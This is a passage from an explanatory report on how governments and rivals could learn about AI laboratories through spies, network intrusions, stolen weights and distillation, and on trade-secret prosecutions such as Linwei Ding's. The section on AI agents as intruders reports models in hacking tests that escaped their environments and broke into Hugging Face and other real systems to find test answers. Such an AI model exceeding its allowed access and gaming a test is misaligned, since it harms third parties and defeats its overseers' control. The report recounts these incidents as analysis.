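Vetrov's documents contained names and orders that Western services could check, whereas the Iraqi exile called Curveball offered technical detail. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that he arrived in Munich in November 1999, asked for political asylum, and told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile plants to make biological weapons. The Germans passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, which had circulated almost 100 reports from him by September 2001.

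Americans could not question him. The German service said he refused to meet them and spoke no English. The only American official who saw him before the war, in May 2000, found that he spoke excellent English. He was also badly hung over at the meeting.

Nobody on the American side took charge of checking him. The DIA's human intelligence branch saw its job as passing reports along and left the checking to the analysts. They could judge only whether his story was technically possible and consistent with what they already believed, and it was both. When satellite pictures showed a wall across the path the mobile plants supposedly used, the analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 cited several sources for the mobile plants, but the others had supplied only one report each, and the DIA had already warned that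 one of them was a fabricator.

Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, says he had warned his superiors about the source. George Tenet, the director, and his deputy, John McLaughlin, deny that the warnings reached them. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. After the invasion, inspectors found no mobile weapons plants, and two suspicious trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

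Weiss complained in the 1970s that officials mistook a lack of evidence for proof that nothing was going on, and he was right. The analysts of Iraq made the opposite mistake and explained away the lack of evidence. The two cases differ in the quality of the source, particularly in whether anyone had confirmed that the source was in a position to know.

Technical plausibility is an even weaker test of a source on AI. Somebody who reads the published papers can describe a believable training run at a laboratory he has never entered. Mulligan warns that language models make such fraud easier. A fabricator can give a model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and his own past reports, and get back a consistent story, along with forged pictures and documents that once required an intelligence service's help. A case officer would do better to ask for something a language model couldn't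 guess, such as an unreleased system's latest test score, which the officer can check when the laboratory publishes the results next month.

### Whether AI makes human sources more valuable

In a March 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan nevertheless argues that human sources will grow in importance as AI spreads, partly because AI makes satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap. Every serious government will have these capabilities, so none will gain much advantage from them. He compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers with statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s, but now that everyone has the models, the profit again comes from noticing what the data leave out.

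He also expects AI to fill the channels used for technical collection with falsehoods. A country could hide each important telephone call among ten fake ones, and an eavesdropper would not know which to believe. A person in the right office might know which call was real. He thinks spies will also return to older methods as forgeries and attacks on encryption make electronic messages less trustworthy. One such method is the dead drop, in which one person leaves an item at an agreed spot for another to collect.

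The opposing argument is that spies will find it much harder to operate at all. Mulligan quotes the journalist David Ignatius, who points out that cameras can record a case officer's route to a dead drop and the agent's visit a week later, and that the recordings last forever. Security services used to lack the staff to search so much footage, but AI can search it for them, recognise faces and flag a stranger who brushes past a known intelligence officer. Small drones could follow each suspected officer around the clock.

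Mulligan answers that surveillance has limits. People drop paper cups in every city every day, and no system can tell which cup holds a memory card. But a security service can examine every cup a suspected spy drops, so he concludes that intelligence officers will need better cover, often non-diplomatic.

He makes a good case that a human source will be worth more, but he accepts that the total supply of human intelligence could still fall, as the surveillance argument suggests. He also accepts that human sources lose value as fewer people have access to the information. An AI laboratory may be one of the first places where that happens. If models run most of the experiments there, the human staff may know the results only in summary, and a source could report no more than those summaries.

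The CIA is acting as though the effort is worthwhile. According to MeriTalk, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September 2026 that competition with China calls for different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information is in the private sector, and that the agency was hiring its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) replied with a claim by the MSS that the CIA's networks in China had suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years. Both agencies have reasons to sound confident, and neither statement shows whether the CIA has any sources in a Chinese laboratory.

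### Conferences, job moves and whistleblowers

Much contact between researchers is lawful and needs no recruitment. Soviet intelligence exploited this during the superpowers' exchange visits in the 1970s. Weiss recalls a 100-person agricultural delegation in which about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures from the Soviet computer industry got visas to see a watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before they arrived to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. The request, which Weiss notes was legal, left the Defense Department no time to object.

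At an AI conference, a visitor can learn which problems a laboratory's staff find interesting, who has stopped publishing and who no longer works with whom. This is mostly gossip, but it can help an intelligence service decide whom to approach and what to ask. A researcher who explains more than their published paper does, out of pride or politeness, may give away a method without breaking any law. A fellow researcher is more likely than a case officer to notice when this happens.

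People who change jobs take what they know with them, and contracts only partly limit what they can share. Most such moves have nothing to do with spying. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States still keeps most of the top Chinese-born AI researchers who already work there, but limited data suggested that more of China's talent was choosing to stay in China rather than leave. If so, fewer people will arrive in the United States with recent knowledge of Chinese laboratories.

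DeepSeek's staff show how narrow that channel already is. Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers and found that more than half had never held a position outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China. American colleagues may still know them, but the knowledge they carried across the Pacific went mainly to China. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that Beijing has also restricted foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which leaves fewer chances to meet them abroad.

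Outsiders can learn something even from a resignation within China. Lin Junyang, a technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026 with a short post on X, and several colleagues reportedly left around the same time, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). A foreign government could see from this that the team was in trouble, but it would have needed a contact there to learn whether the cause was money, strategy or a failed training run.

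Whistleblowers go further, because they set out to reveal what their employer would rather hide. They speak to regulators, legislators or journalists, and a rival government can read the result in the newspaper, as it could with the employees who spoke to Mills. But it can't ask them follow-up questions, and it learns only what they think the public should worry about, so they are more useful on safety practices than on training plans. Whistleblowing also helps China more than the United States, since American employees can speak to the press with much less fear of prison than Chinese ones.

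No defection from a Chinese AI laboratory is publicly known as of early December 2026. Semafor's report that ByteDance is offering stock options to prevent "defections" refers to departures to competitors. Lin left openly, and Guo moved from one Chinese company to another. Both Beijing and a government that received a defector would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that there has been none.

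## What a network intrusion can reveal

An intruder can steal a laboratory's information without recruiting anyone who works there. Much of what the staff know is also on their computers, in records they wrote when they had no reason to impress a foreign government. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single training recipe can exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, so a thief who cannot get it in one form may get it in another.

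### Messages, calendars, code and test results

Internal messages cover the widest range of subjects. Engineers tend to mention that a training run has slipped by a month before anyone corrects the official schedule. They also share impressions of the new model, including problems it solved and easier ones it failed. Messages are probably the best written evidence on safety practices too, because a tester who wants more time usually has to ask for it. They leave out the arguments that cautious staff make only in person.

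Calendars show when a team has reserved its chips, when the safety tests start and when managers will decide on a release. If a calendar copied in April allows three weeks for the tests and a copy from May allows only eight days, something led the lab to shorten them. Calendars reveal almost nothing about how good the model is.

Code mainly interests a rival that wants to copy a laboratory's work. It contains the training methods in usable detail, and the settings file for a training run may list the size of the model, the number of chips and the mixture of data. Code can also reveal a fault in the safeguards that nobody at the laboratory has noticed. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons filters had been off for outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the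 setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. An intruder who read the settings carefully might have found the gap, even though no informant could have reported it for most of that time.

Experiment logs record trial runs, including the many that failed. Researchers seldom publish failures, so a rival that learns which ideas did not work can avoid using computing power to test them. The logs also show how performance improved as trials grew larger, which is the evidence the laboratory uses to plan its next model.

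Test results are the most direct evidence of a model's capabilities. They show what an unreleased model scored and when, and which safety tests it failed. A reader also needs to know how the staff ran each test, because a model given more time or better tools can score much higher.

### What stolen weights show

A rival with a copy of a model's weights can test the model directly instead of trusting someone else's results. It can run the model on its own chips, set its own problems and repeat them as often as it likes, without the developer watching. It can give its own best model the same tests and measure the difference. It can also train the stolen model further to see whether it shows abilities the developer never looked for.

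Testing a stolen model takes far less computing than training it did. By a common rule of thumb, a model that uses *N* weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) needs about 2*N* operations to process one token, and pre-training it on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. If *N* is a trillion and *D* is 20 trillion, pre-training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A thorough test with 10,000 problems, at 100,000 tokens each, takes about 2 × 10²¹, or 1/60,000 as many. A country that is years away from being able to train such a model might be able to test it within days.

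The same formula shows how little the weights reveal about the developer's plans. The thief can read *N* from the file, but not *D*. Training a model on 60 trillion tokens takes three times as much computing as training it on 20 trillion, but the file is the same size. The file also doesn't show how many chips the laboratory has reserved for next year, or which ideas it tried and dropped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, such as how the designers arranged the model's layers. A rival could learn something about the next model from that if the laboratory keeps the design.

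A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it doesn't give the thief a working model. The RAND paper gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned text predictors into usable assistants. A rival that had obtained it before publication could have applied it to successive generations of models, if it had the chips, data and engineers.

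Weights also reveal little about safety practices. The filters and monitors that surround a model are separate programs, and so are the tools that help it with long tasks. Without those tools, a thief might underestimate what the laboratory's own staff can do with the model. Without the filters, though, the thief might be able to do more with it than the public product allows. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with broader filters and Mythos 5 is open only to invited users. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5, the public product, would therefore also have Mythos 5.

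An outsider can sometimes test a restricted model without having its weights. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models and used some that were unrelated to their work. They could access Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but two weeks of access is enough to learn a good deal about what a model can do.

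### Distillation shows only what is on sale

A company can learn from a rival's model without breaking into anything. In distillation, it sends the rival's public model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The student model picks up some of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if it gathers at least about 10,000 exchanges and clearly improves the student at tasks such as programming, hacking or biology.

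Distillation draws on the version of a model that customers use, with its filters on. It could not have revealed the existence of Anthropic's in-house Model 2, and it cannot reveal training plans or how long the safety tests lasted. It is more useful for copying than for spying, although a government could use it to learn how much of an American lead its own companies can recover just by querying the model.

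Developers have begun to restrict the model output that copiers can use. Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and on Fable 5 it also paraphrases remarks the model makes between steps of a task. It admits that these defences are "not yet highly robust" against somebody determined to get round them. It also expects the incentive to steal the weights to grow as legitimate and semi-legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities close.

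Accusations have become an established part of the rivalry. American developers have accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, while China has complained more about intrusion than copying. In October 2025 the MSS accused the US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. The charges are hard to compare because distillation usually breaks a company's terms of service, while intrusion breaks the law nearly everywhere. Neither side's accusations are good evidence of how much it knows about the other's unreleased models.

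### OpenAI in 2023 and 2026, and Huawei before them

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported this, citing two people familiar with the incident, in an article The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff that April but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and, as far as they knew, was a private individual without links to any foreign state.

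An intelligence service would have cared much less about the customers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after six months of in-house use, so a hacker who read the forum early that year may have seen engineers discussing a model the public had never tried. This is a guess, because nobody has published what the hacker took. After the breach, Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

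Three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, got further in July 2026. In *Hacking OpenAI*, they describe how they took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and used them to reach OpenAI's internal code repository (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026). This took less than 72 hours from their initial discovery. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they proposed a harmless change to the code and then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500.

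The test was only partly authorised. OpenAI says its programme for rewarding people who report flaws explicitly excluded the user forum through which the researchers entered. It says it did pay them for the flaw on its own side.

*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that sources told the Wall Street Journal the repository holds "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Hacktron's team reached the code but did not read it, and did not report reaching any model weights. The team thought the accounts might also have given access to employees' email and work chat, wherever staff had connected those services, but did not try. The 2023 hacker had read internal conversations but did not reach the code. A hostile service with Hacktron's access could have obtained both, at least until someone noticed.

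The NSA's operation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, went deeper than either. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported it in March 2014, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The agency had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and obtained executives' email, a list of customers and the source code of some products. It wanted to find out whether the company had ties to the Chinese military, and to be able to spy through Huawei's equipment in the countries that bought it.

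The published documents do not settle the question of Huawei's relationship with the military, even though the NSA was reading the chief executive's email. Perhaps the NSA found the answer and the leaked papers did not include it, or perhaps nobody wrote about the relationship in email. The US government said that it does not pass foreign companies' secrets to American ones. Huawei could not check that, and a competitor would have wanted the same source code that the NSA took for spying.

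### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out RAND's five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024):

| Level | Attacker the laboratory can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a limited, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking services |
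| SL5 | Operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority |

The scale applies to the weights, and a laboratory may guard them much better than its conversations. The weights are a few large files in known places. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, about as much as 100 million memos of 20 kilobytes. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its systems, so removing the weights should be slow and conspicuous, but no practical limit of that kind would stop a memo. RAND has therefore added a parallel scale for methods and know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. A rival that wants to know how far the laboratory has got would target its methods and messages rather than its weights.

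On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' security spending did not match what they say about the dangers of AI.

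Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable complaint about a judgement as fine as "at or just below", since an outsider can't see every defence or weakness. It is a much weaker answer to the main charge, which Anthropic had conceded in August. Its risk report described protections against criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and put sophisticated insiders and states with previously unknown attacks outside their scope. The company said that no frontier developer, including itself, meets that higher standard. Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic can't count on keeping out China, and their dispute is about whether it can keep out a very good criminal gang.

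A low rating doesn't prove that a state has broken in. No government is publicly known to have stolen either company's weights, though a competent service would try to leave no trace. The ratings may also overstate the laboratories' security as time passes. AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, which covers a threat report Anthropic published in September. If so, defences that met SL3 in 2024 might no longer do so. Hacktron's researchers are experienced professionals, but there were only three of them, and they did part of the work with Anthropic's Claude models.

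### Too much material, and some of it false

An intruder can find more material than it can use. Hacktron's harmless change to OpenAI's code was number 1,186,742. GitHub, which hosts the code, numbers proposed changes and reported problems in one sequence, so this repository alone had collected more than a million of them. According to one of the leaked documents, the NSA had more data from Huawei than it knew what to do with.

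Language models have made this less of an obstacle, since they can search a million messages for every mention of a delayed run. But they can't supply what the messages leave out. If an engineer writes that "June is dead", the June run may have failed, or managers may have merged it into a larger one in August. The engineer's colleagues would know which, so a source inside the laboratory could explain the message. This is one reason intelligence services like to have both a human source and access to the network.

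Stolen files also go out of date. From 2012 to 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a thief who lost access today and used the stolen recipe unchanged 16 months later would need four times as much computing power as a laboratory with the latest methods. That pace is an average, and individual methods give an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years. An intruder who stays inside can keep collecting newer files, but the laboratory is more likely to notice the longer the intrusion lasts.

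A laboratory that notices an intruder may leave him in place and feed him false information. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, did this in 1987. He had spent months following a hacker who searched for military files, so he invented a missile-defence project and filled a directory with bogus documents about it. The hacker spent so long reading them that the authorities could trace his call to Hanover in West Germany. The hacker, Markus Hess, was a private individual, as OpenAI's executives believed their own hacker was in 2023, but he belonged to a group that sold what it found to the KGB.

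False technical data could do more harm in AI than Stoll's did. A training method can work on small models and fail on large ones for reasons that even its inventors do not understand. If a rival stole a doctored recipe, it might pass every small-scale test, and the rival might discover the flaw only after months of computing on a full run. The rival might then blame its own engineers. Planting such a recipe is risky, though, because the laboratory's own staff could use it by mistake. The mere possibility of doctored files may be enough to make a thief waste time checking genuine ones.

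### When the intruder is an AI agent

Investigators can no longer assume that somebody wanted a break-in to happen. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a test of hacking skill, some of its models had got from a research environment onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and they searched its servers for them without being told to. They gained administrator control over parts of the company's internal systems and could have altered its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed the intrusion from about 17,600 logged events.

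Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first reported on 30 July, in which Claude models entered real computer systems because an outside test environment was set up incorrectly. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to ai.rud.is, the models acted against real targets in ten of those runs.

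An AI agent looking for test answers on an AI company's servers leaves much the same traces as a spy looking for test results. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity and the company explained it, so the confusion did not last. If a Chinese laboratory's model broke into an American laboratory's network, Beijing might truthfully say that no one had ordered it, but few people in Washington would believe this, partly because real spies could now offer the same excuse. The Chinese laboratory could try to prove its innocence by handing over the full records of the test, but those records would also show the Americans what its unreleased model can do.

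## Prosecutions for stealing AI and chip technology

Few accusations of AI espionage reach court, where the accuser has to produce the files and messages and the defence can dispute what they mean. In the best-documented case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft in January 2026. Less than seven months later, the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Nobody disputed that Ding had copied the files, but prosecutors had failed to prove that he did it for the Chinese government.

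### Two offences with different beneficiaries

Congress created both offences in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and that it is valuable because others don't know it. The forbidden acts are the same for both offences. They include stealing a secret, copying, photographing, uploading or sending it without permission, and receiving it in the knowledge that somebody stole it. The other elements differ, as the text of the two sections in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* shows:

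| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone except the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Thief's state of mind | Intends or knows that the offence will benefit that government or body | Intends the benefit, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer |
| Link to trade | None needed | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
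| Longest sentence per count | 15 years | 10 years |

The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in California and neighbouring states, gives the law's definition of a foreign instrumentality, which is any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned chipmaker qualifies, but a private start-up in Beijing normally doesn't, even if the government welcomes its success.

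Section 1831 favors prosecutors in some ways. Before trial, Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no government had sponsored the theft and he had disclosed nothing. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, holding that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure and that the benefit to the foreign government may be reputational, strategic or tactical, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). But he also warned that a benefit to China as a country, or to Ding financially, would not be enough, because the thief must have the Chinese state in mind.

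Prosecutors usually prove such an intention through messages, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A competent intelligence service tries to leave no such evidence. It may approach an engineer through a recruiter or an investor, and the engineer may never learn who wanted the documents. If he doesn't know that his theft will benefit a government, he may not be guilty of economic espionage, even though a government planned it.

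### How Ding copied the files

Ding was born in China, moved to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains AI models. According to The Wire China's account, based on the trial, he then copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The copying removed authors' names and folder labels, which Google's monitoring software relied on to recognise confidential material.

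Ding uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. That month he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, who was looking for a chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him the job in June at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. In August Yuan asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Many engineers who change employers rely on the same distinction, and Ding might have stayed within the law if he had taken only what he could remember.

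By the spring of 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors identified 105 of them as containing trade secrets. They told the jury that the uploads kept pace with his business plans and that he copied more files when Chinese investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

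Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and set out to build his own company, Zhisuan, which would sell software for running thousands of AI chips as a single supercomputer. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains founders and takes a share in their companies. He listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created himself. The day before MiraclePlus was due to call the reference, Ding downloaded a voice-disguising program.

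MiraclePlus accepted him. In November, while still employed by Google, he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms on this scale. On one slide, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

### How Google found out

Google's monitoring caught very little of this. One system records about three trillion data points a day on employees' computer activity, but nobody noticed Ding's uploads for more than a year. In early December 2023, security staff noticed that he had moved 66 files to a personal account, and an investigator arranged a video call. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

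Meanwhile, an intern had been swiping Ding's badge at the California office at his request. The internet address of Ding's laptop showed that he was in China, but nobody compared it with the badge records.

Ding was caught because someone outside Google, whose name is still unknown, told the company about the presentation in Beijing in the last days of December. Investigators went back through the logs and found hundreds of uploads, many with file names that matched the code names of Google's most advanced chips. Google called in the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents broke down Ding's door the next morning, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

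### The verdict and the acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024. Eleven months later they sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged each category twice, once as theft and once as economic espionage. To link Ding to the Chinese state, they relied on his application in autumn 2023 to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach world standards in computing infrastructure. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he had hoped to work with two government-controlled bodies on an AI supercomputer and on AI chip design.

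The defence argued that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. It also denied that they were trade secrets, because more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of them and some carried no confidentiality notice. The jurors deliberated for about three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

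According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria had already said at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if a different country had been involved. In June 2026 he upheld the theft convictions, finding overwhelming evidence that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. He took longer over the espionage counts. His main difficulty was that Ding made the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state bodies began in September 2023.

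Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports two answers from the prosecutors. First, they said that a jury could reasonably infer that Ding had planned to work with the state from the beginning. Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intention in the spring from his intention in the autumn. Second, they pointed out that Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was certainly courting state bodies. The judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as a second theft, and added that the prosecutors had never told the jury to treat the December download as a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

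On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He ruled that no rational jury could have been sure that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

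He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This amateurishness is some evidence that no intelligence service was directing Ding, though services sometimes have clumsy agents. The ruling is narrower than the headlines about it, since it leaves open whether Chinese officials wanted the files. A better-argued case over the December download might also have gone differently.

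On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing against the theft convictions, and the Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal.

On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities tied to MiraclePlus, under a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had supported it. Neither finding required proof of what the Chinese government knew or what Ding intended for it. China's commerce ministry called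 the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI owed nothing to stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### What the files could have told a government

Ding's files described the computing systems that train Google's models, including the design of its own AI chips, called TPUs, and of its systems built from graphics chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. A foreign analyst might have used the files to work out how large a training run Google's data centres could support and which bottlenecks its engineers were trying to remove. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to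 make it less dependent on Nvidia. A Chinese official facing American limits on Nvidia's exports would obviously have wanted to know how another company managed with fewer Nvidia chips.

Such information also stays useful for longer than a training schedule, because chips take years to design and data centres take years to build. But nothing in the seven categories dealt with which model Google would train next, how its unreleased models scored or how long it tested them for safety. Although Ding had spent four years at one of the world's leading AI companies, his collection would have been almost worthless on those subjects.

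There is no evidence that any government read the files. Prosecutors did not show that Ding had forwarded them to anybody, or even that he had opened them after uploading them. Some information may have got out through a video he shared with MiraclePlus in August 2023, which an executive there watched. The video was supposedly a demonstration of his own product, but prosecutors said it showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built.

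The expert witnesses disagreed about how useful the documents were. Steve Novak, for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. The prosecution's experts thought the documents would let a competitor skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. This disagreement was central for a company that wanted to copy the system, but a government that only wanted to know what Google could do would have learned something from the files even if Novak was right.

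The defence's figure of 160,000 people with access is also alarming because it means there are so many potential sources. If each person independently had only a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a source in a given year, the chance of at least one source that year would be about 80% (1 − 0.99999^160,000 ≈ 0.80).

### Micron, DuPont and state-owned defendants

American prosecutors have failed to convict two state-owned companies, even though state ownership should make the link to a foreign government easy to prove.

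In 2018, US prosecutors indicted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese maker of memory chips, and United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer developing technology for it. They alleged that engineers who left the American company Micron for UMC had taken Micron's designs with them. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade secret theft and paid a $60 million fine, and prosecutors dropped the more serious charges against it. A judge sitting without a jury acquitted Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and conspiracy in February 2024. She ruled orally, and the one-page order doesn't discuss her reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*.

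The other case concerns titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in a wide range of products. DuPont had an efficient way of making it, and Chinese officials had wanted the process since the early 1990s. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, recruited DuPont employees to obtain the process and sold the results to companies in the state-owned Pangang Group under contracts worth roughly $28 million. A jury convicted him in 2014 under the Economic Espionage Act, and he received 15 years in prison. Unlike the evidence against Ding, the evidence against Liew included a state-owned customer, signed contracts and payments, all in place during the theft.

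Pangang itself was much harder to prosecute. It spent years disputing whether the government had properly served it with a summons, and then claimed the immunity of a foreign state. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, an account by the law firm Sidley, explains that this claim failed because the immunity law requires direct majority ownership by the state. The espionage law is broader and counts a company as a state instrument if the government substantially controls it. Pangang could therefore count as a state instrument that benefited from espionage without qualifying for the Chinese government's immunity.

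The trial finally began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the case without explanation, in a way that bars it from bringing the charges again. Sidley suggests that the charges were very hard to prove because the events took place in two countries, some of them decades earlier. That is plausible, but the department could also have had diplomatic reasons or trouble with a witness. The case is good evidence that such prosecutions are slow and can easily fail, but it does little to establish whether Pangang was guilty.

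### Chip cases in Asia

South Korea and Taiwan have less trouble with this element, because they can punish people for taking certain protected technologies abroad whether or not a foreign government was meant to benefit. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer he had joined. A few months earlier another South Korean court had sentenced a Chinese engineer at SK Hynix to 18 months for a case in which the engineer printed thousands of pages of technical documents shortly before leaving for Huawei.

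The recipient can be a company outside China, even one in a friendly country. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets from the 2-nanometre process, the most advanced production method at TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading AI chips. They sought sentences of up to 14 years. The main defendant had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-production machines, and the prosecutors said he wanted the information to help his new employer win more of TSMC's business.

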